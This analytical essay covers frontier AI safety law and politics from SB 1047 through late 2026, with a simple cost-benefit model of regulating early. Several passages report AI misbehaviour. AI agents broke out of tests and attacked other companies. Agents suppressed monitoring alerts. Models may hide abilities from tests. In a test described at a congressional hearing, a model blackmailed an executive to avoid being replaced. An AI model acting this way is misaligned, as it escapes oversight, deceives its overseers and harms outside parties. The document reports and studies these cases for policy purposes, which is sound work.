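Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut down any model they controlled. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have sent their safety plans to the state attorney general,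 who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) begins by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" (quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024), whether or not a system would work in a high-risk setting or make critical decisions. He also argued that, because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a false sense of security when smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

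The complaint about settings makes sense for a biased hiring tool, which does no harm until an employer uses it, but much less sense for the severe risks that SB 1047 addressed. If a model contains information on how to make a pathogen more lethal, someone may be able to extract it through an email assistant as easily as through a laboratory tool. A system may also escape its developer's control before any customer has used it.

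Newsom was right that a small model could be dangerous, and the most likely example is a specialised biological model. But legislators could have passed a second law for small models. Almost every law leaves something out, so the worry about false security would rule out nearly all legislation.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, for advice. In their June 2025 report, they recommended rules in proportion to the risk, third-party evaluations, and thresholds based on more than a model's size, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025).

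Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on this advice. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. An analysis for a California Assembly committee described it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large" frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not punish employees responsible for safety who tell the authorities about a catastrophic risk.

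A large developer must also publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and it must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties but face no equivalent fine.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

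Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework, so a company that promises little can comply easily. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The result is close to the Seoul commitments with fines added. SB 53 also keeps the 10²⁶ threshold, so Newsom signed a law that is open to the same complaint about size he made when he vetoed the earlier bill. The complaint matters less here because a transparency duty does little damage if it falls on the wrong company, and a state department must review the definitions every year.

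SB 53 left out the annual audits that SB 1047 would have required. In February 2026, Wiener predicted that audits might return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Newsom himself revived the idea seven months later, sooner than Wiener had predicted.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the version the legislature had passed. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Illinois's law, SB 315, resembles the other two but adds annual outside audits. Meanwhile, the federal government has tried to block such state laws.

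| | EU AI Act (largest models) | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure models | Safety plan, annual audit, shutdown ability, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents |
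| Time to report an incident | Without undue delay | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Never took effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |

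The European and Californian laws differ far more in their penalties than in their duties. A company with sales of $20 billion could be fined $600 million (3% of sales) in Europe, but at most $1 million (0.005%) per violation in California. Bad publicity may worry such a company more than the Californian fine.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, which prepare for AI audits but don't require developers to undergo them. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organisations" that can assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Newsom ordered state agencies to implement both laws quickly.

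Auditors have difficulty staying independent if the companies they audit choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to get more work. In November, a panel of four experts advising Newsom recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Auditors assigned by the state would be less likely to lose work for reporting problems.

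### Enforcement up to December 2026

In late August 2026, within a month of receiving its new powers, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. More than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data had to provide them and explain how they were complying with EU copyright rules. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, security and outside evaluation. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, noted that the requests were not simple to answer, despite being titled "Simple request for information". The Commission can fine a company for a false or misleading reply, and can evaluate a model itself if the replies are inadequate.

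Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations, and in October the Commission asked them about the attacks. According to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that talk of extinction might be marketing, but that a company which calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had sent more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected anyone in the EU, and what the companies had changed.

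Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly not until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

The Commission might lose such a case. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these attacks. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the attacks as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, the Act has a serious gap, because it would apply to a dangerous model only after the tests most likely to reveal the danger. SB 53 at least requires large developers to assess the risks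 of internal use.

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect in California, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and rated its cybersecurity risk "high", the first of its models to get that rating. OpenAI's published framework required safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour at that level, and the Midas Project said the company had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only when a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this one did not.

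Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI conceded its framework was "ambiguous" on the point and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The case at least shows that since 2026, under SB 53, a company that departs from its own framework can face a lawsuit as well as embarrassment.

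On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older law over a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He claimed that OpenAI had broken the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly through misleading statements about safety, and that its testing was a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that Bonta wanted a court to change OpenAI's practices, take away any profits from the misconduct and impose a penalty of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each occasion as one violation, the penalty would be only about $200,000 per defendant, so an order to change OpenAI's practices would matter far more.

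OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that California had singled out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The suit will probably take years to resolve.

SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the attack. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out that the law's definition of an incident requires deaths, injuries or a catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's disclosure in October that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts comes closer to that category than the attack on Hugging Face does. Newsom's panel recommended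 a broader definition and a 48-hour reporting deadline.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma." AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks and how to reduce them builds up slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or unnecessary, while those that wait for strong evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

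Newsom's veto message is the best-known official argument for more evidence. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a disaster, but he objected to a law without an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of what AI systems can do and where their abilities are heading.

Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and co-authors including Li made a fuller case in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They argued that researchers disagreed so widely about the risks that policymakers were receiving contradictory advice. They wanted policy to address "marginal risk", the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools. By that test, a chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook would not justify a new law. They asked for more research on risks, more openness from developers, early-warning systems and better defences. They also wanted governments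 to work out in advance which findings would justify which policies.

Marginal risk is a good test for misuse, because researchers can compare people who have a model with people who have only a search engine. It works less well for loss of control, because search engines have never broken out of a test and so provide no useful baseline. More importantly, the proposal is a case for monitoring, so critics can fairly cite it against a licensing scheme, but they misread it if they cite it against a transparency law.

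AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agreed that evidence is indispensable but argued that a high standard of proof can prevent people from gathering the evidence needed to meet it. Companies hold most of the evidence about their own models. If the law doesn't require them to test for a danger or report what they find, outsiders have little to show a legislature. The legislature then declines to act for lack of evidence, so the companies still have no duty to produce any.

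Casper and his colleagues compared this with tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries called for more research to delay regulation. They listed 15 requirements governments could impose to produce evidence, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

The tobacco comparison is a little unfair to Bommasani and his colleagues, who were asking companies to disclose more. Scientists also had strong evidence by the mid-1960s that smoking caused cancer, whereas nobody in 2024 had comparable evidence that AI would escape control. But the central argument is right, and events in 2026 support it. Only OpenAI could have supplied the figure of more than 80 lost agents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta said he still didn't know the full extent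 of the problem because the company had not answered his detailed questions.

SB 53 provides some of what Casper and his colleagues wanted. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) present the law's transparency rules as a way to generate evidence for later policy. But much of that evidence will stay within government, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests and gives the public only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. The EU's AI Act has a different weakness. In an open letter relayed by Uuk, three research and advocacy groups complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check.

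Casper's argument shows why a government should require tests and reports before it has proof of danger. It does not directly support limits on development, because a government would still need a separate reason to think a model dangerous before banning it.

### A model of acting now or waiting

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

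Suppose AI poses a real danger with probability *p*. If the danger is real, it will cause a loss *L* unless someone prevents it. A regulation would cost *c* and prevent a share *e* of the loss. A government can regulate now or wait until it knows whether the danger is real. If it waits and the danger is real, it will find out too late to act with probability *q*.

If the government acts now, it pays *c* whatever happens, and with probability *p* it also suffers the part of the loss that the rule doesn't remove:

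cost of acting now = *c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*

If it waits and the danger turns out to be imaginary, it pays nothing. If the danger is real and the government learns this too late, it suffers the whole loss. If it learns in time, it adopts the regulation then and pays the same as if it had acted at the start:

cost of waiting = *p*[*qL* + (1 − *q*)(*c* + (1 − *e*)*L*)]

Acting now is better when its expected cost is lower. Putting the terms in *c* on one side and those in *L* on the other gives:

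*p* · *q* · *e* · *L* > *c* · [1 − *p*(1 − *q*)]

The left side is the loss that only early action can prevent, which requires that the danger is real, the warning comes too late, and the rule works. The right side is the cost that waiting might save. It is slightly less than *c* because a government that waits will sometimes pay for the regulation anyway. When *p* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and makes little difference.

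Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger is real, that it would cost $10 trillion, and that the regulation would prevent a fifth of that loss. If waiting has an even chance of being too late (*q* = 0.5), acting now is worthwhile for any regulation that costs less than about $10 billion. If waiting would be too late only one time in twenty (*q* = 0.05), the limit falls to about $1 billion. Two people could agree about how likely and how bad the danger is and still disagree about a $5 billion regulation, because they disagree about how much warning there will be.

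In the formula, doubling *q* has almost the same effect as doubling *p* or *L*, so the speed of AI progress matters about as much as the size of the risk. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology that will spread slowly, as electricity did, will choose a low *q* and can reasonably wait for evidence.

The time it takes to make law also matters. The EU took more than five years to go from the Commission's proposal to enforcement, and California took almost two years from the introduction of SB 1047 to the day SB 53 took effect. Lawmakers who wait for proof of danger can act in time only if they get that proof at least that long before the harm occurs.

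Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gap between convincing evidence and disaster is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten years. A legislature that needs two years to act will be too late 20% of the time, and the break-even cost in the example is about $4 billion. If AI progresses twice as fast, the gap shrinks to between zero and five years, the same legislature is too late 40% of the time, and the break-even cost rises to about $8 billion. A legislature that needs five years would be too late half the time at the slower pace and every time at the faster one.

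Newsom's change of mind fits this pattern. In September 2026, after the attacks by AI agents, he asked state agencies for recommendations on several things that SB 1047 would have required, including outside evaluators and a "kill switch" to turn off dangerous systems. SB 1047's audits would have begun in January 2026, but no one can tell whether an auditor would have noticed the flaws that Bonta alleges in OpenAI's testing environment. A kill switch alone would probably not have helped much in July, because a developer has to notice a problem before it can switch anything off, and the attack went on for about two and a half days. California got its evidence without a catastrophe, but it learned of the danger from an attack on another company.

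### What the model omits

In the model, a regulation can only help or do nothing. But a bad one could make the danger worse, for example by delaying safety research or by moving development to a country with weaker rules. In that case *e* is negative, and a government should not adopt the regulation even if it costs nothing. A harmful rule may also stay in force after evidence shows that it does harm, because legislatures repeal laws slowly.

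The model also assumes that the truth comes out by itself and costs nothing. Casper and his colleagues deny exactly that. A small change to the model shows how much their point is worth. Take a government that has decided to wait, with *q* at 0.5, and suppose that the regulation it might adopt later costs $10 billion. A reporting law that prevents no harm directly, but brings enough early warning to reduce *q* to 0.4, saves this amount on average:

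*p* × 0.1 × (*eL* − *c*) = 0.01 × 0.1 × ($2 trillion − $10 billion) ≈ $2 billion

The reporting law is therefore worth having if it costs less than about $2 billion, even though the government is still holding off on restrictions. The actual reduction in *q* could be much smaller, but so could the cost. A tenth of that reduction would still justify spending $200 million. This is the best argument for laws like SB 53, and it applies even for someone who thinks there is a 99% chance that the danger isn't real.

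The model gives much less support to bans. Even if a ban removed 90% of the loss, the limit at *q* = 0.5 would be about $45 billion, which is probably a small fraction of what people would lose by doing without new AI. A supporter of a ban has to assume a much higher *p* or *L* than the example uses.

Some supporters would say that *L* can't be given a monetary value. If the loss is human extinction, it is hard to see what sum could represent it. Setting *L* to infinity doesn't help, because every regulation with any chance of working would then pass the test at any cost, including regulations that conflict with each other. For such losses a government needs another standard, such as the highest probability of extinction it would accept. The model still shows that the government should care how late the warning will come.

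### Rules that wait for a trigger

If slow lawmaking is part of the problem, a government can pass a law early and have it take effect only when the danger appears. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, described a version of this for companies and governments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay the model if they aren't ready.

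His main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A developer would test its models regularly for that ability and would not have to do anything else until one had it. The developer could then release that model only if ordinary users had no easy way to get such help from it, and might also have to protect the model from theft.

In the model, the government pays for the tests now but incurs *c* only if the danger turns up, and it no longer loses two to five years to legislation. People who disagree about AI can also agree on the commitment. Someone who thinks AI models will never be able to help build a weapon should expect it never to take effect, and so has little to lose by agreeing. Such a commitment seems better than acting on guesses or waiting for proof, at least where people know what X and Y should be.

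The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much an if-then commitment depends on the wording of its condition. OpenAI had made such a commitment, and its model reached the capability named in it. The company and its critics then disagreed about whether the condition had a second part. OpenAI wrote the commitment, tested the model and was the first to judge what the commitment meant. SB 53 makes such commitments binding but lets the company choose both the condition and the response. Newsom's panel recommended that the state set baseline standards for everyone and require independent tests during training as well as before release, which would take at least two of those three tasks away from the developer.

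A trigger also depends on tests that work, so a model that recognises a test and hides the ability would never set it off.

The second half of the commitment is even harder for loss of control. For weapons, developers have a fair idea of what Y should include, such as filters on dangerous questions and better security. For a system that might evade its overseers, the obvious protection is closer monitoring, but OpenAI research published in late 2026 found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If no adequate protection exists when a model reaches the trigger, the company can keep its commitment only by delaying. A company under pressure from rivals has good reason to break that promise, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets a state enforce a delay the company hasn't written into its own framework. Newsom's panel wanted California to be able to order an emergency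 shutdown and to limit the use of AI to design its own successors, but either power would need a new law.

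## 2025: Competition with China becomes the main frame in Washington

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His stated reasons for the rescissions concerned diversity programmes, the border and climate policy. Developers no longer had to tell the federal government when they trained a very large model or how it had performed in safety tests.

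Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to look for anything agencies had done under Biden's order that hindered this policy. The text mentions safety only when it cites the title of Biden's order.

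On the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower reported cost. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. The national security commission had warned in 2021 that China could take the lead in AI, but R1 gave politicians a sudden, visible event to point to. No comparable event had yet drawn attention to the risk of losing control of AI.

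### The Paris summit

France held the third international AI summit on 10 and 11 February. The first, at Bletchley Park, had about 100 participants and focused on safety. The Paris summit had more than 1,000 and was mostly about investment and adoption, according to *France’s AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments.

Vice President JD Vance told the delegates he had not come to discuss AI safety. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that restricting AI's development would unfairly help the companies already in the lead. He also said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", a line quoted in The Spectator's *Read*. Vance granted that this didn't mean all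 safety concerns "go out the window", a remark that got less attention but was picked out by Hodges (2025) in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

China was the other theme. Vance said that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", the German broadcaster DW reported. Adamson and Madhani (2025) described a widening three-way rift over the future of AI.

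American business groups and free-market think tanks welcomed Vance's speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* presents it as a rejection of European precaution. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, approved of the move away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, though dozens of countries did, including France, China and India, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The declaration contained little about safety, so the refusals are weak evidence that either government had turned away from AI safety. Britain objected that it didn't sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. The Americans gave no official reason, the Law Gazette noted, though CSIS relays reports that they disliked its emphasis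 on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, also urged countries not to sign because it found the text too vague.

European leaders also changed the subject. President Emmanuel Macron talked about opportunity, as did Ursula von der Leyen, who had quoted the extinction statement in 2023. Discussion of loss of control continued at side events, where Yoshua Bengio presented the first *International AI Safety Report*.

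### The institutes and the Action Plan

Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and would also assess Chinese systems and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

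After they were renamed, both institutes moved away from present harms more than from severe ones. Britain's institute continued to study loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human direction. CAISI kept its voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics had complained in 2023 that talk of extinction drew attention away from bias and discrimination. Officials dropped those subjects in 2025, but for reasons other than concern about extinction.

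The White House published its plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July. Most of its roughly 90 proposals would speed up construction, exports or the government's own use of AI. One told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they decided where to send discretionary money. But the plan also acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and it kept a good deal of risk research:

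- The Pentagon's research agency would lead a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on control, and on resistance to attack.
- CAISI would evaluate frontier models for national security risks, together with their developers.
- Federally funded laboratories would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, which makes it harder to obtain the ingredients of a pathogen.

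Apart from the DNA rule, these measures were mostly research and voluntary testing, and a plan cannot appropriate money. Still, an administration that disliked regulation and wanted to win the race with China had decided that monitoring was worth paying for. Official concern with severe risk declined much more in speeches and binding rules than in the work of the testing bodies.

### The moratorium on state laws

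With Biden's order gone, the states were the most likely source of binding rules. House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed in May by one vote.

The Senate could pass that bill with a simple majority only if its provisions dealt with the budget, so Ted Cruz, chair of the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband funding. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that critics feared the condition could apply to the whole $42.5 billion programme, while Cruz said it covered only a new $500 million. The smaller sum would average $10 million per state, which California and New York might well have given up to keep their laws.

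Supporters of the moratorium argued that companies could not compete with China while following 50 sets of rules. Technology trade groups lobbied for it, and American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, announced at least $1 million in advertising. Many of the most effective opponents were Republicans. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders wrote against it in the *Washington Post*, and Senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul reportedly asked their party's leader to remove it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had also objected.

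Blackburn wanted to protect children and Tennessee's musicians, whose voices AI can imitate. Other opponents objected to Washington overriding the states, or distrusted the technology companies. All of them objected that Congress was offering nothing to replace the state laws. Their reasons had little to do with extinction. Blackburn briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions, then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

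Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since even Cruz voted for removal once the deal collapsed. The vote does still show that competition with China wasn't enough to persuade senators to block state laws without a federal substitute.

Two witnesses at a House hearing the week before had argued for such a substitute in terms meant to appeal to industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, both warned that an accident with no laws in place would lead to extreme overregulation. Beall said this had happened to nuclear power after a laissez-faire start. His history is doubtful, because American reactors needed federal licences long before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but it is plausible that legislators write worse laws when they are frightened.

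In the autumn Trump tried again to have federal law override state AI laws, which is known as preemption. Congressional leaders declined to put preemption in the annual defence bill, so on 11 December he signed an executive order. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with laws on that list could lose some broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws but leave child safety rules in place.

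A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so every state law remained in force unless a court or Congress blocked it. The order could still discourage states from passing new ones, since defending a law in court is expensive. The only state law Trump singled out was Colorado's, which deals with discrimination by algorithms, not severe risk.

### The House China committee asks about loss of control

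The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which exists to study competition with China, held the hearing where Beall and Clark spoke on 25 June 2025. John Moolenaar, its Republican chair, opened by comparing AI to the space race, and members spent much of the time on chip smuggling and electricity. But members of both parties also asked about loss of control, according to the committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

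Clark described a laboratory test of Claude Opus 4, then his company's most advanced model. Researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails suggesting that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some trials, it threatened to reveal the affair unless he kept it running. Clark said models from every major laboratory behaved similarly, though only in extreme experimental situations. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry. Clark said no, because companies do this research and publish it, but Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

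He was right to be unconvinced. Publication makes people aware of a problem but doesn't solve it, and Clark himself asked how to make sure American companies kept publishing.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that conduct AI research. Clark answered that if a system occasionally tries blackmail, nobody would want it designing its own successor. Beall said the danger starts when a system can build its successors, and that the government should be testing for that ability. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a loss of control in China or Russia could endanger everyone even if America managed its own systems well. She had run out of time, so she asked for the answer in writing. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, said he was drafting a bill to keep AGI off the market until people knew it was safe.

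Transformer wrote that the hearing showed an awareness that would have been unthinkable months earlier. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi said some of the questions were excellent but complained that most of the discussion assumed winning was what mattered. Both descriptions fit the transcript. Members still raised concerns about loss of control, but now usually when discussing how to beat China.

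An informal study gives a rough picture of views on AI across all of Congress, including the 500 or so members outside the committee. Its creator, working alone, used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for every member's public statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on three scales: how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how far competition with China drove their views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, so the study can't be older than that.

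The search found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, and they did not lean towards either party. The published list names ten Republicans and eleven Democrats and allied independents. Most of the scores on existential risk looked like noise, but the majority of the most worried members were Democrats. The list suggests why the party balance differs between the two results, since it describes five of the Republicans, but none of the others, as concerned only about losing an AI race to China.

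These results are weak evidence. A model's scores vary from run to run, and the researcher checked only some of them by hand and called the exercise subjective and noisy. Public statements also depend on who gets asked. Tokuda's place on the list rests largely on her question at the June hearing, and one Republican qualified mainly through a podcast from 2023. A better study would probably still find that few members had said anything serious about AGI, but the party lean on existential risk might disappear because it depends on a handful of people.

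### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, and so did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year.

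The heads of the leading AI companies had signed the 2023 extinction statement but did not sign this one. It also went further than the pause letter by asking for a ban with no end date. In a poll the institute commissioned, 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe, or should never be built. An advocacy group chose the questions, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

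The statement didn't explain how scientists could reach a consensus about a system nobody was allowed to build. Studying weaker systems might partly settle the question, but someone would have to decide when that evidence was enough. The statement also didn't explain how a prohibition would apply in China, which most people in Washington would have asked about first.

### The race argument

The argument that made a ban, and even modest rules, look dangerous in Washington has four steps:

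1. The first country to build much more powerful AI will gain a decisive advantage.
2. China will not stop, whatever the United States does.
3. Safety rules slow American developers down.
4. Safety rules therefore make a Chinese victory more likely, and so increase the danger.

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, gave a very strong version of the first premise at the June hearing. He said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably set the rules for the rest of the world, and compared the contest to the race for the atomic bomb. That comparison supports his claim less than it seems to, because the United States won that race and had the only atomic bombs for four years, but couldn't stop the Soviet Union from dominating eastern Europe or building its own bomb.

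AI could be different, because a system that designs its own successors might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. But people are also most likely to lose control of that kind of system, and a lead is much less useful to a country that can't control what it has built. Beall told the committee that there were two races, one against China for commercial and military advantage and one of "humanity against time". Anyone who thinks AI will be powerful enough to decide the first race has to take the second seriously. Someone who expects AI to be merely very useful can worry less about both, but in that case a delay of a few weeks would only postpone the benefits by a few weeks.

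The second premise is probably true if it means that China won't stop on its own. Beijing aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, overstated the case when he told the committee he suspected that nobody in China was having a parallel conversation about the risks. China had signed the Bletchley declaration, announced its own counterpart to the safety institutes around the time of the Paris summit, and in July 2025 proposed a global body for AI cooperation. But such gestures are easy to make, and Clark said that DeepSeek's models had the same dangerous abilities as American ones without the safeguards. Nobody had tested whether China would accept a limit that both sides could verify. Beall wanted the US to hold narrow talks on that question if uncontrollable systems seemed close, and to keep competing on everything else.

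Mahnken also called China a "fast follower" that improves on other people's inventions. Thezvi pointed out that a fast follower will also keep up with a leader that speeds up. If American companies move faster and Chinese companies copy them sooner, both countries will reach dangerous systems earlier and the gap between them will hardly change.

Committee members argued most about whether safety rules slow developers down. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said safety and speed seemed to conflict. Clark replied that airbags and seat belts had helped the car industry grow, and that his company had so far seen no trade-off. Clark had an interest in saying so, because Anthropic sells its models partly on their reliability. His analogy is also flawed, because an airbag protects the car's buyer, who will pay for it, whereas protection against loss of control mostly benefits everyone else.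 Mahnken agreed with Johnson that too much emphasis on safety could reduce speed.

How much a safety rule slows AI development depends on the rule. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident takes staff time but barely slows research. Clark estimated that a thorough search for one kind of hidden behaviour would occupy one of Anthropic's teams for about a month. Other teams can work on the next model in the meantime. Requiring a company to get a licence before it begins training could cause a much longer delay. Safety rules are also only one influence on speed. When Moran asked Clark for the most important thing America wasn't doing to win, Clark chose electricity. Torres said China had added about eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024.

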